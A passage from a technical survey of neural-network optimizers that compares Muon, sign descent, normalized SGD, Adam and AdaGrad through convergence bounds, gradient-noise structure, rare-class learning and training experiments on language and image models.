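
| Step | Update for G | Singular values | Frobenius length | Decrease per unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized SGD | G/√10 | 0.95 and 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Sign descent | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 and 0 | 2 | 3.00 |
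| Muon | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

Muon moves equally along both directions, but to first order it lowers the loss less per unit of Frobenius length than the other two steps do. Any advantage must come from the curvature of the loss or from what happens over many steps.

If the parameters a and b of the earlier quadratic loss (100a² + b²)/2 are the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 weight matrix, the gradient is diagonal too. Muon then moves both parameters by η, as AdaGrad's first step does. With η = 1, one step from (1, 1) reaches the minimum, but one step from (1, 10) leaves b at 9. If a and b instead form a single column, Muon is normalized SGD and moves almost entirely along a. Muon doesn't measure curvature, and whether it moves the parameters equally depends on how they are arranged in a matrix.

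In *MALT*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that Muon converged much more slowly on the loss ½‖AXB − C‖², where X holds the parameters, as they made the curvature more uneven. They then scaled the momentum's rows and columns by running averages of squared gradients, orthogonalized the result, and applied the same scaling again. This method beat Muon in training three sizes of GPT-2, although squared gradients are an unreliable guide to curvature.

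### When equal singular values help

In 2025 Damek Davis and Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy gave a condition for a single spectral step to have a better guarantee than a gradient step. Let the columns of X be the inputs that reach a layer. A step Δ changes the layer's outputs by ΔX, and suppose that the loss rises above its linear approximation by at most (L/2)‖ΔX‖_F². Two standard inequalities bound this change:

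‖ΔX‖_F ≤ ‖Δ‖_F × (spectral norm of X)

‖ΔX‖_F ≤ (spectral norm of Δ) × ‖X‖_F

The smoothness constant is thus L times the squared spectral norm of X for Frobenius steps, and L‖X‖_F² for spectral steps. The guaranteed decrease is the squared dual norm of the gradient over twice the smoothness constant, so the spectral step has the better guarantee if

(nuclear norm of G)²/‖G‖_F² > ‖X‖_F²/(spectral norm of X)²

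The right-hand side is the stable rank of the inputs, which is near 1 when they lie mostly along one direction. For the example G, the left-hand side is 16/10 = 1.6. If the inputs' second moment is proportional to [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the stable rank is 4/3 and the comparison favors the spectral step. If the inputs vary equally in both directions, the stable rank is 2 and the comparison favors the ordinary gradient step. In general, it favors spectral steps when a layer's inputs are concentrated but its gradient is not. The comparison uses upper bounds for one step, so it does not show which method trains faster.

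In 2025, Weijie Su studied a different case, a step under curvature that is the same in every direction, including its higher-order terms, and concluded that making the singular values more equal is a change in the right direction but making them exactly equal may not be optimal. A simple penalty shows why. Suppose a step with singular values sᵢ along the gradient's directions gains Σσᵢsᵢ minus a penalty of Σsᵢᵖ/p. The best choice is sᵢ = σᵢ^(1/(p−1)). With p = 2, a quadratic penalty, the step is the gradient itself and keeps the 3-to-1 ratio. With p = 4, the ratio falls to 1.44. It reaches 1 only as p grows without limit, when the penalty becomes a hard cap on the largest singular value.

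*Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies these benefits in structured matrix problems. But developers train language models on mini-batches, and the polar factor of a noisy mini-batch gradient may differ greatly from that of the true gradient.

### Noise can undo the balancing

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Does Muon Precondition?*, studied this problem without momentum. Suppose that the true gradient Ḡ is a d × d matrix and that the mini-batch adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. They proved in October 2026 that, when the noise is much larger than the gradient,

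average polar factor ≈ (c_d/σ) Ḡ

with an error of order (‖Ḡ‖_F/σ)³ for fixed d. The constant c_d is the average nuclear norm of a matrix of standard normal entries, divided by d².

The proof uses symmetry. Isotropic noise has the same distribution after any rotation of its rows or columns, so the linear map from a small gradient to the average step must have the same symmetry. The only such maps multiply every matrix by the same number. The second-order term vanishes because reversing the gradient reverses the average step.

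For the example gradient with σ = 100, c₂ is about 0.57, and Muon's average step has singular values of about 0.017 and 0.006. Each step has two equal singular values, but the average keeps the gradient's 3-to-1 ratio. SGD with learning rate ηc_d/σ has the same average step to first order. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 8 × 8 matrices.

Sign descent and normalized SGD have the same problem. For a single parameter, c₁ is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so a mean gradient of 0.1 with noise of standard deviation 1 gives an average sign of 0.08, as in the earlier calculation for sign descent. Normalized SGD gives the same kind of result by symmetry. Under heavy isotropic noise, the average step of all three methods is therefore a rescaled gradient, and the choice of norm affects only the scale.

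The proposition covers only the average of one step, not the spread of the steps or a whole run. Its assumption of isotropic noise is also unrealistic, since mini-batch noise in neural networks usually has a strong structure. In the small networks of Thomas and colleagues, the second moment of the gradients came to align with the Hessian. The result implies that a proof of Muon's advantage in very noisy training must use the structure of the noise. A bound on the total variance, which most convergence theorems assume, is not enough because it allows isotropic noise.

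### Learning rare associations

Chen and colleagues then analyzed sampling noise. In their model, a weight matrix stores associations between queries and answers, much as a language model might store facts. Association j appears in the data with probability p_j, and the queries and answers are orthogonal vectors. The network's margin on a query is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one.

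With two associations, they found the exact batch size at which Muon without momentum stops neglecting the rarer one. Let the rare association have frequency p, so a batch of B examples misses it with probability (1 − p)^B. Such a batch increases only the frequent association's margin. Once that margin is far ahead, its errors are tiny, so any batch that includes the rare association spends almost the whole step on it. The gap closes if batches of this kind are in the majority, which requires (1 − p)^B < ½, or

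B > log 2/(−log(1 − p)) ≈ (log 2)/p

For p = 0.01, the threshold batch size is 69 examples. With batches of 10, about 90 percent of batches contain no example of the rare association, and the frequent margin grows about nine times as fast as the rare one. With batches of 100, only 37 percent contain no such example, and both margins grow at the same long-run rate.

This theorem does not distinguish Muon from normalized SGD. With only two possible answers, the gradient always has rank one, so its polar factor is the gradient divided by its Frobenius norm. The threshold therefore applies equally to a normalized SGD step on the layer.

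The two methods differ when there are more associations, because the gradient then has several singular values. Chen and colleagues grouped the associations into blocks of equal frequency. With the full dataset in every batch, each margin between answers in the same block grows by exactly η per step under Muon, whatever the frequency. A Frobenius-normalized first step would instead move each margin in proportion to its frequency. With small batches, a margin doesn't move in steps where its association is absent, and the association appears with probability of about Bp_j when Bp_j is small. When Bp_j is large, the margin again grows by η per step, with an error of order η/√(Bp_j). The same batch size can therefore be large enough to balance the common associations but too small to balance the rarest ones. These estimates apply near a balanced state and do not prove that the balance lasts through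 a long noisy run.

Noisy labels weaken the effect further, because the gradient noise persists even at the best weights. Chen and colleagues predicted that, near those weights, Muon reduces its errors at a rate proportional to √(Bp), while SGD does so at a rate proportional to p. An association a hundred times rarer would therefore be learned ten times more slowly with Muon and a hundred times more slowly with SGD. The derivation replaces the true noise with an isotropic approximation, but simulations of the full model gave an exponent of 0.494, close to the predicted ½.

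In this model, sign descent can turn an update for one association into an update for another if the queries do not line up with the coordinate axes. Chen and colleagues simulated this with one example per batch, a rare association of frequency 0.05, and queries rotated by 66 degrees. Sign descent steadily lowered the rare association's margin, while Muon slowly raised it. Muon does not change an association that is absent from the batch, because the polar factor is zero in every direction where the gradient is zero. Normalized SGD also leaves absent associations unchanged.

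### Momentum as a noise filter

Since noise can hide the balance that orthogonalization is supposed to create, it matters that Muon averages gradients first. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later*, modeled each gradient as a signal in a few fixed directions plus noise that is uncorrelated between steps. The signal survives averaging and the noise shrinks. With T = 1/(1 − β), they proved that, with probability at least 1 − 1/√(2T − 1), the largest singular value due to noise is at most

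(noise size)/(2T − 1)^(1/4)

while the signal's singular values lose at most the same amount from a fixed fraction of their typical size. At β = 0.95, the value in Jordan's usage example, 2T − 1 is 39 and the noise bound falls by a factor of 2.5. The bound holds with a probability of at least 84 percent. The average noise energy falls by the full factor of 39.

Orthogonalizing before averaging gives strong signal directions and weak noise directions the same size, so the average can no longer use their original sizes to separate them. In the extreme case covered by the isotropic-noise result, a long average of polar factors approaches (c_d/σ)Ḡ, which is the direction of ordinary SGD, with no balancing left. If one averages first and the remaining noise is small, the polar factor balances the signal's directions.

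Li and colleagues compared averaging gradients before orthogonalizing, averaging after, and Muon without momentum on a small GPT model and a 350-million-parameter LLaMA model. Averaging first gave the lowest validation loss throughout. They also proved that, with a long enough memory, averaging first aligns the step better with the signal on average than either alternative. The proof assumes that the signal's directions stay fixed, which holds only for a limited time in training, and it omits the Nesterov momentum that many Muon implementations use. Current convergence bounds for Muon do not show a benefit from long memory.

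For associations, Chen and colleagues calculated that momentum reduces the variance of the sampled frequencies as much as a batch of size

B(1 + β)/(1 − β)

would. The factor (1 + β)/(1 − β) equals 2T − 1, so at β = 0.95 a batch of 100 has the variance of one with 3,900 examples. In simulations of the two-association problem, runs with different batch sizes and decay rates gave nearly the same imbalance when this effective batch size was the same. The match is not exact, since the momentum still contains old gradients for an association that the current batch lacks.

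A longer memory also makes the momentum lag behind the changing gradient. Chen and colleagues' estimates suggest choosing β so that 1 − β is much larger than η and much smaller than Bp_j. Rarer associations therefore need a longer memory, and one decay rate cannot suit both rare and common ones. Chen and colleagues also tested a variant from Zhu and colleagues that adds a slower average in directions where the loss appears flat. On a language model with 120 million parameters, it lowered the final validation loss from 3.010 to 2.989. They ran each method only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

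## Do the guarantees beat SGD and normalized SGD?

The analysis of rare associations covers one model of the data. Proving an advantage over SGD for all smooth losses is difficult, because under the standard assumptions no optimizer can do substantially better.

### The Euclidean barrier

Yossi Arjevani and colleagues proved that any method that uses only noisy gradients of the loss needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ of them, in the worst case, to find a point where the gradient has length ε. SGD's T^(−1/4) rate matches this bound under the same assumptions of Euclidean smoothness and bounded variance. Fang and colleagues note that the bound also matches SGD's dependence on Δ₀, L and σ, so a better optimizer could improve on SGD's guarantee by at most a numerical factor.

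Jiang and colleagues studied noiseless problems in which each coordinate i has its own smoothness constant L_i. Even with a preconditioner, any deterministic gradient-based method needs more than L_max Δ₀/ε² gradients in the worst case to find one shorter than ε, where L_max is the largest L_i. Plain gradient descent needs at most twice that many. In the proof, an adversary answers every query with the gradient (ε, 0, …, 0) and then constructs a loss that agrees with all the answers. This loss depends only on the first coordinate, so a method gains nothing from adjusting its steps in the others.

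### Preconditioning, then normalizing

Within this setting, the best a preconditioned method can do is match. Fang and colleagues proved that it does so if one normalizes after preconditioning:

x_new = x − η Dm/‖Dm‖₂

The proof follows the one for normalized SGD, with one change. If the eigenvalues of D lie between a and b, then ‖Dm‖ is at most √b ‖D^(1/2)m‖, so the gain mᵀDm/‖Dm‖ is at least ‖D^(1/2)m‖/√b. Replacing m by the gradient plus the momentum error e costs at most ‖e‖, and what remains is at least ‖∇f‖√(a/b). With κ as the cap on the condition number b/a, the result is

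average of ‖∇f‖ ≤ √κ × [Δ₀/(ηT) + Lη/2 + 2 × (average of ‖e‖)]

The bracket is the bound for normalized SGD. The method can use the same learning rate and momentum as normalized SGD, so the user does not need to know κ.

The factor √κ multiplies every term, but the rates in the theorems include it in a constant. With κ = 100 the bound is ten times larger, and at a rate of T^(−1/4) offsetting that takes 10,000 times as many steps. The estimate is not very loose for a badly chosen D. At κ = 100, D allows an angle of up to about 79 degrees between the step and the gradient. The cosine of that angle is about 0.2, and the proof uses 0.1.

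The theorem allows any D with a bounded condition number, including the identity and preconditioners that shrink the wrong directions. Setting D to the identity gives normalized SGD, whose rates are already tight, so no theorem this general can improve on them. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that proving a speedup would require using the structure of a particular algorithm. They prove that normalization limits the damage from a poor preconditioner. They leave layerwise normalization to future work.

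Clipping does not give the same protection, because D and the gradient it multiplies depend on the same mini-batch. Suppose a single parameter has a true gradient of 1 and noise of +10 or −10 with equal probability, so the mini-batch gradient g is 11 or −9. Let D be 1 when g is positive and 2 when g is negative. Dg then averages (11 − 18)/2 = −3.5, so the parameter moves uphill on average. A clipping threshold of 20 changes nothing, and clipping g to length 5 before preconditioning still gives an average of −2.5. Normalizing after preconditioning cancels D here, because multiplying m by a positive number does not change its sign.

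The example follows the paper's one-step construction, which supports the claim that clipping may fail but does not show a full run diverging. Fang and colleagues leave momentum out of the clipping analysis and argue that it could not remove the dependence between D and the gradient. Momentum does help in this example, though. If D still depends on the newest gradient and θ = 0.9, the average of Dm is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 1, which has the right sign.

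### A guarantee in the method's own dual norm

To separate the methods, theorists measure smoothness, noise and the final gradient in norms other than the Euclidean one. The argument for normalized SGD carries over to any norm. Suppose that a step of size r in the chosen norm changes the gradient by at most Lr in the dual norm. Let t be the unit-size step with the largest inner product with m, so that ⟨m, t⟩ = ‖m‖†, and let e = m − ∇f(x) as before. The step x_new = x − ηt has size η, and ⟨e, t⟩ is at most ‖e‖†. The earlier proof needs nothing more, so with dual norms in place of Euclidean ones it gives

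average of ‖∇f‖† ≤ Δ₀/(ηT) + Lη/2 + 2 × (average of ‖e‖†)

Each method is therefore guaranteed a small gradient in its own dual norm: the Euclidean norm for normalized SGD, the sum of absolute entries for sign descent, and the nuclear norm for Muon. Gratton and Toint pair norms with their duals in the same way for adaptive methods that assign different norms to different layers. They also show by example that their adaptive version of Muon cannot have such a guarantee under bounded variance alone, so they assume more about the noise.

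The three guarantees are not directly comparable. For an m × n gradient with m ≤ n, the nuclear norm is between one and √m times the Frobenius norm, so a nuclear norm below ε is a stronger conclusion than a Frobenius norm below ε. The smoothness assumption is also stronger, because a loss's smoothness constant under the spectral norm, L_S, is at least its Frobenius constant L_F and can be as large as mL_F.

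### Three separations from SGD

Jiang and colleagues gave the first separation between diagonal AdaGrad and SGD on nonconvex losses. They assume a smoothness constant L_i and a noise variance σ_i² for each coordinate, and measure the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries. Without noise, and with Δ₀ treated as a constant, AdaGrad's bound after T steps is of order √(ΣL_i/T), up to logarithms. For SGD with any constant learning rate, there is a loss on which the gradient stays at least of order √(d L_max/T), where d is the number of parameters. Suppose d = 100, L₁ = 1 and the other L_i are close to zero. The number of steps needed to reach a given gradient size then scales with ΣL_i ≈ 1 for AdaGrad and d L_max = 100 for SGD. If all the L_i equal 1, both quantities are 100 and AdaGrad has no advantage.

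The steepest coordinate limits SGD's learning rate, as it did on the two-parameter quadratic loss. Here the 99 flat coordinates can together account for a large part of the sum of the gradient entries' absolute values. The noise term has the same factor of d if the noise is also concentrated in the coordinate with the largest smoothness constant.

Tao, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, proved a similar separation for sign descent. They replace the separate smoothness constants with one constant under the largest-entry norm and keep the separate variances. Sign descent without momentum, using large batches, needs a number of gradients of order

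LΔ₀/ε² + (Σσ_i)² LΔ₀/ε⁴

and a lower bound shows that this is tight. For SGD with a constant learning rate and no momentum, the number is at least of order

dLΔ₀/ε² + d(Σσ_i²) LΔ₀/ε⁴

The noiseless terms differ by a factor of d. The noise terms differ by a factor of χ = d Σσ_i²/(Σσ_i)², which is 1 if every coordinate is equally noisy and d if only one coordinate is noisy.

Tao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Muon Wins*, extended the comparison to matrices and added momentum to both sides. Let N be the noise in the gradient of an m × n layer with m ≤ n. They assume a positive semidefinite matrix Σ for which

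E[NNᵀ] ⪯ Σ²

The total variance is then at most ‖Σ‖_F², and the eigenvalues of Σ describe how the noise is spread over the directions of the layer's smaller side.

| Comparison | Smoothness measured in | Gradient measured in | Gain without noise | Gain in the noise term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGrad and SGD | Separate constant per coordinate | Sum of absolute entries | Up to d | Up to d |
| Sign descent and SGD | Largest-entry norm | Sum of absolute entries | d | 1 to d |
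| Muon and SGD, with or without momentum | Spectral norm | Nuclear norm | m | m to m² |

The gains are ratios of step counts up to constant factors, and for AdaGrad up to logarithms as well.

### Muon's formulas

Muon's upper bound comes from the general inequality above, plus a bound on the noise in the momentum. If the momentum averages noise matrices with weights a_k, the average Z satisfies E[ZZᵀ] ⪯ (Σa_k²) Σ². The nuclear norm of Z is the trace of (ZZᵀ)^(1/2), and because the square root is concave, its expected value is at most ‖Σ‖_nuc √(Σa_k²), where ‖Σ‖_nuc is the nuclear norm of Σ. So ‖Σ‖_nuc plays the part that σ played for normalized SGD. The number of gradients that Muon needs to reach a nuclear norm of ε is, up to constants,

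L_SΔ₀/ε² + ‖Σ‖_nuc² L_SΔ₀/ε⁴

and for SGD, with or without momentum, it is

mL_SΔ₀/ε² + m²‖Σ‖_F² L_SΔ₀/ε⁴

Tao and colleagues proved matching lower bounds for both formulas. These bounds hold for every fixed learning rate and momentum setting once ε is small enough.

The factor m in SGD's first term already appears when the loss depends only on w, the average of the m diagonal entries of the weight matrix. If the loss has slope u in w, each diagonal entry of the gradient is u/m, so the nuclear norm is u. An SGD step changes each diagonal entry, and therefore w, by ηu/m, while a Muon step changes w by η. Each SGD step therefore lowers the loss by ηu²/m. Because η cannot exceed 2/L_S without risking divergence on some other loss in the class, SGD needs at least mL_SΔ₀/(2u²) steps to lower the loss by Δ₀.

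For the noise term, Tao and colleagues made the sign of this slope depend on the signs of the entries in the matrix's first column. The mini-batch noise is usually zero there, but occasionally a large pulse flips one entry's sign and reverses the direction of descent. A larger η moves w faster but also allows more frequent flips under the same noise bound, and the two effects cancel. SGD therefore moves back and forth on a slope of order (m²‖Σ‖_F² L_SΔ₀/T)^(1/4) for the whole run. Momentum doesn't help, because the construction can delay each new pulse until the velocity from the last one has died out.

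For a layer with m = 1,000 and a total noise variance ‖Σ‖_F² of 1, the table gives the coefficient of L_SΔ₀/ε⁴ for each method.

| Noise | ‖Σ‖_nuc² (Muon) | m²‖Σ‖_F² (SGD) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic: Σ is a multiple of the identity | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Concentrated almost entirely in one direction | about 1 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Muon's coefficient improves as the noise becomes more concentrated, and SGD's doesn't change.

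These gains hold only for very long runs. The proof of the last formula for SGD with momentum requires T to be at least m⁴‖Σ‖_F²/(L_SΔ₀), which is 10¹² steps when m = 1,000 and ‖Σ‖_F² = L_SΔ₀. The same theorem gives weaker lower bounds for shorter runs. The longest language-model run in the paper's experiments had 20,000 steps.

### Noise measurements and training runs

Both papers checked whether real gradient noise is concentrated. In the Muon paper, Tao and colleagues computed hundreds or thousands of mini-batch gradients at fixed weights during training and used them to estimate Σ for each weight matrix. They report χ = m‖Σ‖_F²/‖Σ‖_nuc², which ranges from 1 to m and is the factor by which concentration enlarges Muon's gain. In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, χ never exceeded 1.82. In language models with 124 million, 130 million and 1.34 billion parameters, the largest values were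 over 15, nearly 30 and over 70.

The noise was most concentrated in the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values of the attention layers. In Pythia-6.9B, an openly released language model, the median χ for these matrices was 16.4 halfway through training and 17.3 at the end. For the matrices that produce the output of the attention and feed-forward layers, χ mostly stayed between 1 and 3. Even the largest values are far below the maximum possible value, m, which was 768 to 4,096 in these models.

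Training results went in the predicted direction. On ResNet-20, Muon led SGD with momentum early on, but both ended at about 91.5 percent accuracy. On all three language models, Muon reached a much lower loss. At 1.34 billion parameters, the final validation losses were 3.22 for Muon and 6.22 for SGD with momentum. A loss of 6.22 corresponds to choosing among about 500 equally likely tokens, so SGD had barely trained the model.

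That comparison is probably unfair to SGD. Tao and colleagues used one random seed, and for the 1.34-billion-parameter model they list a single peak learning rate, 0.001, and describe no search. In the smaller runs they searched over five rates and chose 0.001 for Muon and 0.01 for SGD. The SGD rate was the largest they tried, so its best rate may be higher even there. The large gaps at smaller scale suggest that Muon would still do better, but the size of the gap at 1.34 billion parameters is not reliable.

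The experiments in the sign-descent paper used three seeds and no momentum for any optimizer. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Measure | SGD | Sign descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Test accuracy (percent) | 90.19 | 89.44 | 90.18 |
| nanoGPT | Validation loss | 6.84 | 4.60 | 3.67 |
| LLaMA | Validation loss | 6.76 | 4.43 | 3.58 |

Tao and colleagues also found that the noise varied more between coordinates in the two language models than in ResNet-20 at all five stages they measured along the SGD runs. The ranking of optimizers thus agrees with the theory, but the size of the gain agrees less well. ResNet-20's matrices have m between 16 and 64, so the formulas predict a gain of at least that order for Muon even with isotropic noise, but the final accuracies show none. A worst-case theorem does not have to predict an ordinary run, but that also makes the agreement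 on language models weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation.

None of these experiments includes normalized SGD. Sign descent and Muon both fix the size of their steps, so their lead over SGD could come from that alone.

### The missing baseline

The lower bounds in the two papers are for SGD with a fixed learning rate, so they do not apply to normalized SGD, whose effective learning rate, η/‖m‖, changes during training.

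An upper bound for normalized SGD under the Muon assumptions takes two steps. First, L_F is at most L_S and the total variance is at most ‖Σ‖_F², so the earlier theorem for normalized SGD with momentum bounds the average Frobenius norm of the gradient by a constant times

√(L_SΔ₀/T) + (‖Σ‖_F² L_SΔ₀/T)^(1/4)

once T is large. Second, the nuclear norm is at most √m times the Frobenius norm. Multiplying by √m and solving for T gives a step count of order

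mL_SΔ₀/ε² + m²‖Σ‖_F² L_SΔ₀/ε⁴

This is the same formula as SGD's. Normalized SGD is therefore no worse than SGD on this class of problems, but an upper bound cannot rule out that it is better.

Without noise or momentum, a variation on the diagonal example settles the question. Take the loss h(w) + (a/2)y², where w is again the average of the diagonal entries, h has slope u over a long stretch, y is one off-diagonal entry, and a = L_S/2. The nuclear norm of the gradient is at least u as long as the slope lasts. Choose the starting value of y so that the gradient's Frobenius norm is ηa/2. The normalized step then multiplies the gradient by 2/a, which sends y to −y. The norm stays the same, so y flips sign forever. Meanwhile w moves by only 2u/(am) per step and the loss falls by 2u²/(am). Using up a height of Δ₀/2 takes

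amΔ₀/(4u²) = mL_SΔ₀/(8u²) steps

If η is too small for such a y to exist, we can start at y = 0, where w moves by η/√m, which is less than 2u/(am). If η is larger than about 4ε/L_S, the method fails on a one-parameter loss that repeats with period η, because every step lands on a point with slope ε. So for every fixed η, normalized gradient descent needs on the order of mL_SΔ₀/ε² steps in the worst case.

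By the general inequality, Muon with exact gradients needs at most 2L_SΔ₀/ε² steps. This bound is smaller than the worst case of normalized gradient descent once m exceeds 16, and about 60 times smaller at m = 1,000. Fixing the step's length does not remove the dimension factor, because one steep direction can keep the gradient large, which holds the effective learning rate at the value gradient descent would need.

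This evidence doesn't settle the noise term for normalized SGD. The hard problem for SGD relies on rare, large pulses of noise, which normalization shrinks, so the argument doesn't apply to normalized SGD. Two other 2026 papers, one by Hübler and colleagues and one by Zhang and Lin, prove matching upper and lower bounds when the expected squared nuclear norm of the noise is limited. As Tao and colleagues describe them, these bounds concern Muon-type methods, so they show how well Muon performs without showing how badly normalized SGD can do. Their noise term for Muon keeps a factor of m, because a single number for the noise has to cover every way it could be spread over the directions.

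### Losses that favor neither method

All the separations compare methods on a class of losses with a given L_S, and the hard losses in that class have L_F about as large as L_S. For the loss ½‖W‖_F², the gradient is W, so L_F = 1 and L_S = m. The noiseless step count is then of order mΔ₀/ε² for both Muon and normalized SGD, so Muon's gain disappears. With isotropic noise, the noise terms are also equal, at m²‖Σ‖_F²Δ₀/ε⁴. With noise in one direction, Muon's formula is still smaller by a factor of m.

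Low-rank gradients shift the comparison further toward normalized SGD. The conversion from the Frobenius norm to the nuclear norm costs √m only if the gradient's singular values are all about equal, as in the diagonal example. If the gradients have rank at most r, it costs √r, and the bound for normalized SGD becomes

rL_SΔ₀/ε² + r²‖Σ‖_F² L_SΔ₀/ε⁴

Under isotropic noise, Muon's noise term is m‖Σ‖_F² L_SΔ₀/ε⁴. With m = 1,000 and r = 10, the coefficient is 100 for normalized SGD and 1,000 for Muon, so normalized SGD has the better guarantee. Muon's guarantee becomes better when r exceeds √m, or about 32. If the noise is concentrated in one direction, Muon's coefficient is 1, and its guarantee is better for every r above 1.

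These are upper bounds for both methods, and Muon may also do better than its general formula when gradients have low rank. An and colleagues argued in their work on one-sided Shampoo that gradients in deep learning are typically close to low rank. SGD and normalized SGD are slowest in the opposite case, on losses whose gradients spread evenly over all m directions.

### Isotropic noise

Muon's thousandfold gain under isotropic noise seems to contradict a proposition by Chen and colleagues, which says that Muon's average step is only a rescaled gradient when isotropic noise is much larger than the gradient. In the Muon paper, Tao and colleagues call the two analyses consistent because both find that Muon benefits most from structured noise. But for isotropic noise, the first analysis gives a gain of order m and Chen's gives none. Three differences explain this disagreement.

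"Isotropic" means different things in the two papers. Chen and colleagues add independent normal noise of equal size to every entry of the gradient. Tao and colleagues call the noise isotropic if Σ is a multiple of the identity, which restricts only the average of NNᵀ. This allows noise that lies entirely in one column of the matrix, as it does in their hard problem for SGD. The noise in that problem also consists of rare pulses, so it is far from normally distributed.

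The second difference is momentum. Chen and colleagues' proposition covers Muon without it. Tao and colleagues' theorem uses a memory that grows with the length of the run, with

1 − β = √(L_SΔ₀)/(‖Σ‖_nuc √T)

For m = 1,000, isotropic noise with ‖Σ‖_F² = L_SΔ₀, and a million steps, 1 − β is about 0.00003, so the momentum averages over some 30,000 gradients, compared with about 20 for the common choice β = 0.95. With the smaller 1 − β, the remaining noise is about as large as the gradient that the theorem guarantees the method will reach, so orthogonalization can balance the directions again.

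A lower bound for SGD means that some problem in the class is hard for it, which is compatible with the proposition that one kind of noise gives Muon no special direction. When the noise is independent and equally strong in every entry, and the batch is small and the memory short, the worst-case gain of m gives no reason to expect Muon to train faster.

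## Experiments that separate normalization from adaptation

Worst-case bounds give little idea of how much each part of an optimizer contributes in an ordinary training run. Experiments can measure this by comparing methods that differ in only one part. Normalized SGD changes only the length of SGD's step, while sign descent and Muon also change its direction. Adam and Shampoo add a running second moment, which many researchers call adaptation.

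### Training without noise

Adam beats SGD by a much larger margin on language models than on image classifiers. In 2020 Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues suggested that noise was the cause, because the errors of mini-batch gradients had heavy tails in language models but were close to normally distributed in image models. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) by removing the noise. They trained two image classifiers, two transformer language models and a question-answering model. They increased the batch size about fourfold at a time until every gradient covered the whole dataset, and tuned a constant learning rate separately for each optimizer and batch size.

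On the language tasks, the gap between Adam and SGD grew with batch size, whereas it should have closed if noise caused it. SGD followed nearly the same loss curve at every batch size above a certain point, while Adam needed fewer steps as the batches grew. With large batches, Adam without momentum beat SGD with momentum on the language tasks. Full-batch runs take far fewer steps than mini-batch runs, so Kunstner and colleagues also compared batch sizes after similar numbers of steps, and the gap still widened with batch size.

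They then added normalized gradient descent and sign descent to the comparison. With small batches, normalized gradient descent beat sign descent, which could be worse than plain SGD. With the full dataset, sign descent beat normalized gradient descent. Normalization improved on SGD but soon stopped benefiting from larger batches, while sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap to Adam and beat Adam on some problems. Without noise, fixing the length of the step gave part of Adam's advantage, and changing its direction, as sign descent does, gave more.

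The small-batch results probably understate how well both normalized methods can perform. Kunstner and colleagues normalized each gradient and then averaged the results, which keeps the bias that Cutkosky and Mehta avoided by averaging first. The order matters less with full-batch gradients, which have no such bias. Kunstner and colleagues also fixed momentum at 0 or 0.9 instead of tuning it.

### Rare words

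Classes occur more unevenly in language than in most image datasets. A language model predicts the next token, so every token in the vocabulary is a class. Zipf's law approximates the frequency of the k-th most common word as proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words, each word outside the 1,000 most common then accounts for fewer than one in 12,000 words of text, but together these words make up about 38 percent of it. An optimizer that makes little progress on rare classes therefore fails to reduce much of the loss.

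In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) sorted the tokens of a text collection by frequency and split them into groups that each covered about 10 percent of the data. When they trained the smallest GPT-2 model, SGD made little or no progress on the groups with the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on all groups.

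To check that imbalance was the cause, they created it in image data. On the MNIST digits, which have ten equally common classes, both gradient descent and Adam drove the loss to zero. They then added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and stamping a barcode in the corner. The new classes made up half of the data. Adam made progress on both halves, but gradient descent made almost none on the new classes. Results were similar for a ResNet-18 and vision transformers on ImageNet, where SGD and Adam performed alike when the classes were equally common, and Adam did better when the frequency of the kth most common class was proportional to 1/k.

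A weighted quadratic shows why fixing the length does not solve this. Suppose each class k has one parameter w_k and the loss is the sum of π_k w_k²/2, where π_k is the class's frequency. Gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies the error w_k by 1 − απ_k each step. If the most common class has frequency 0.1 and a rare one 0.0001, then α = 10 removes the common error in one step but only 0.1 percent of the rare one. The rare error takes about 4,600 steps to fall a hundredfold, and any α above 20 diverges on the common class. Normalization multiplies both updates by the same number, so the fraction of the error removed per step is still a thousand times larger for the common class. Sign descent moves both parameters by the same amount, whatever their frequencies.

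The experimental results matched this calculation. Kunstner and colleagues trained the last layer of a small transformer with gradient descent, normalized gradient descent, sign descent and Adam, each with and without momentum. Normalization and momentum helped, but changing the update direction helped much more on the rare classes, and sign descent performed about as well as Adam. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved SGD, which supports the explanation, although the reweighting changes the objective.

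When classes are imbalanced, the size of the gradient can also stand in for curvature. In a linear classifier, gradient and Hessian sizes were unrelated across classes at the start of training. Once the model began to classify examples correctly, each class's examples supplied most of the curvature for that class's weights, so both the gradient and the Hessian became larger for common classes. Dividing by the gradient's size was then roughly equivalent to dividing by the curvature. Kunstner and colleagues also proved, for a simple dataset and infinitely small steps, that gradient descent is slow on rare classes but sign descent is not.

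Class imbalance slows gradient descent only when the inputs also overlap. When Kunstner and colleagues made the examples nearly orthogonal, gradient descent fitted every class quickly. They don't claim that rare classes are the only reason Adam outperforms gradient descent.

### Adam and the sign of the momentum

Sign descent comes so close to Adam in full-batch training that it is unclear whether Adam needs its second moment. The fairest test compares Adam with momentum sign descent, also called Signum, which averages the gradients and then takes the sign. Two large studies disagree about how Signum compares with Adam. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) reports that the two had similar performance and stability, and that Adam behaved much like Signum when its two decay rates were equal. The paper conjectures that Adam's main benefit is that the second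 moment can have a different decay rate from the momentum.

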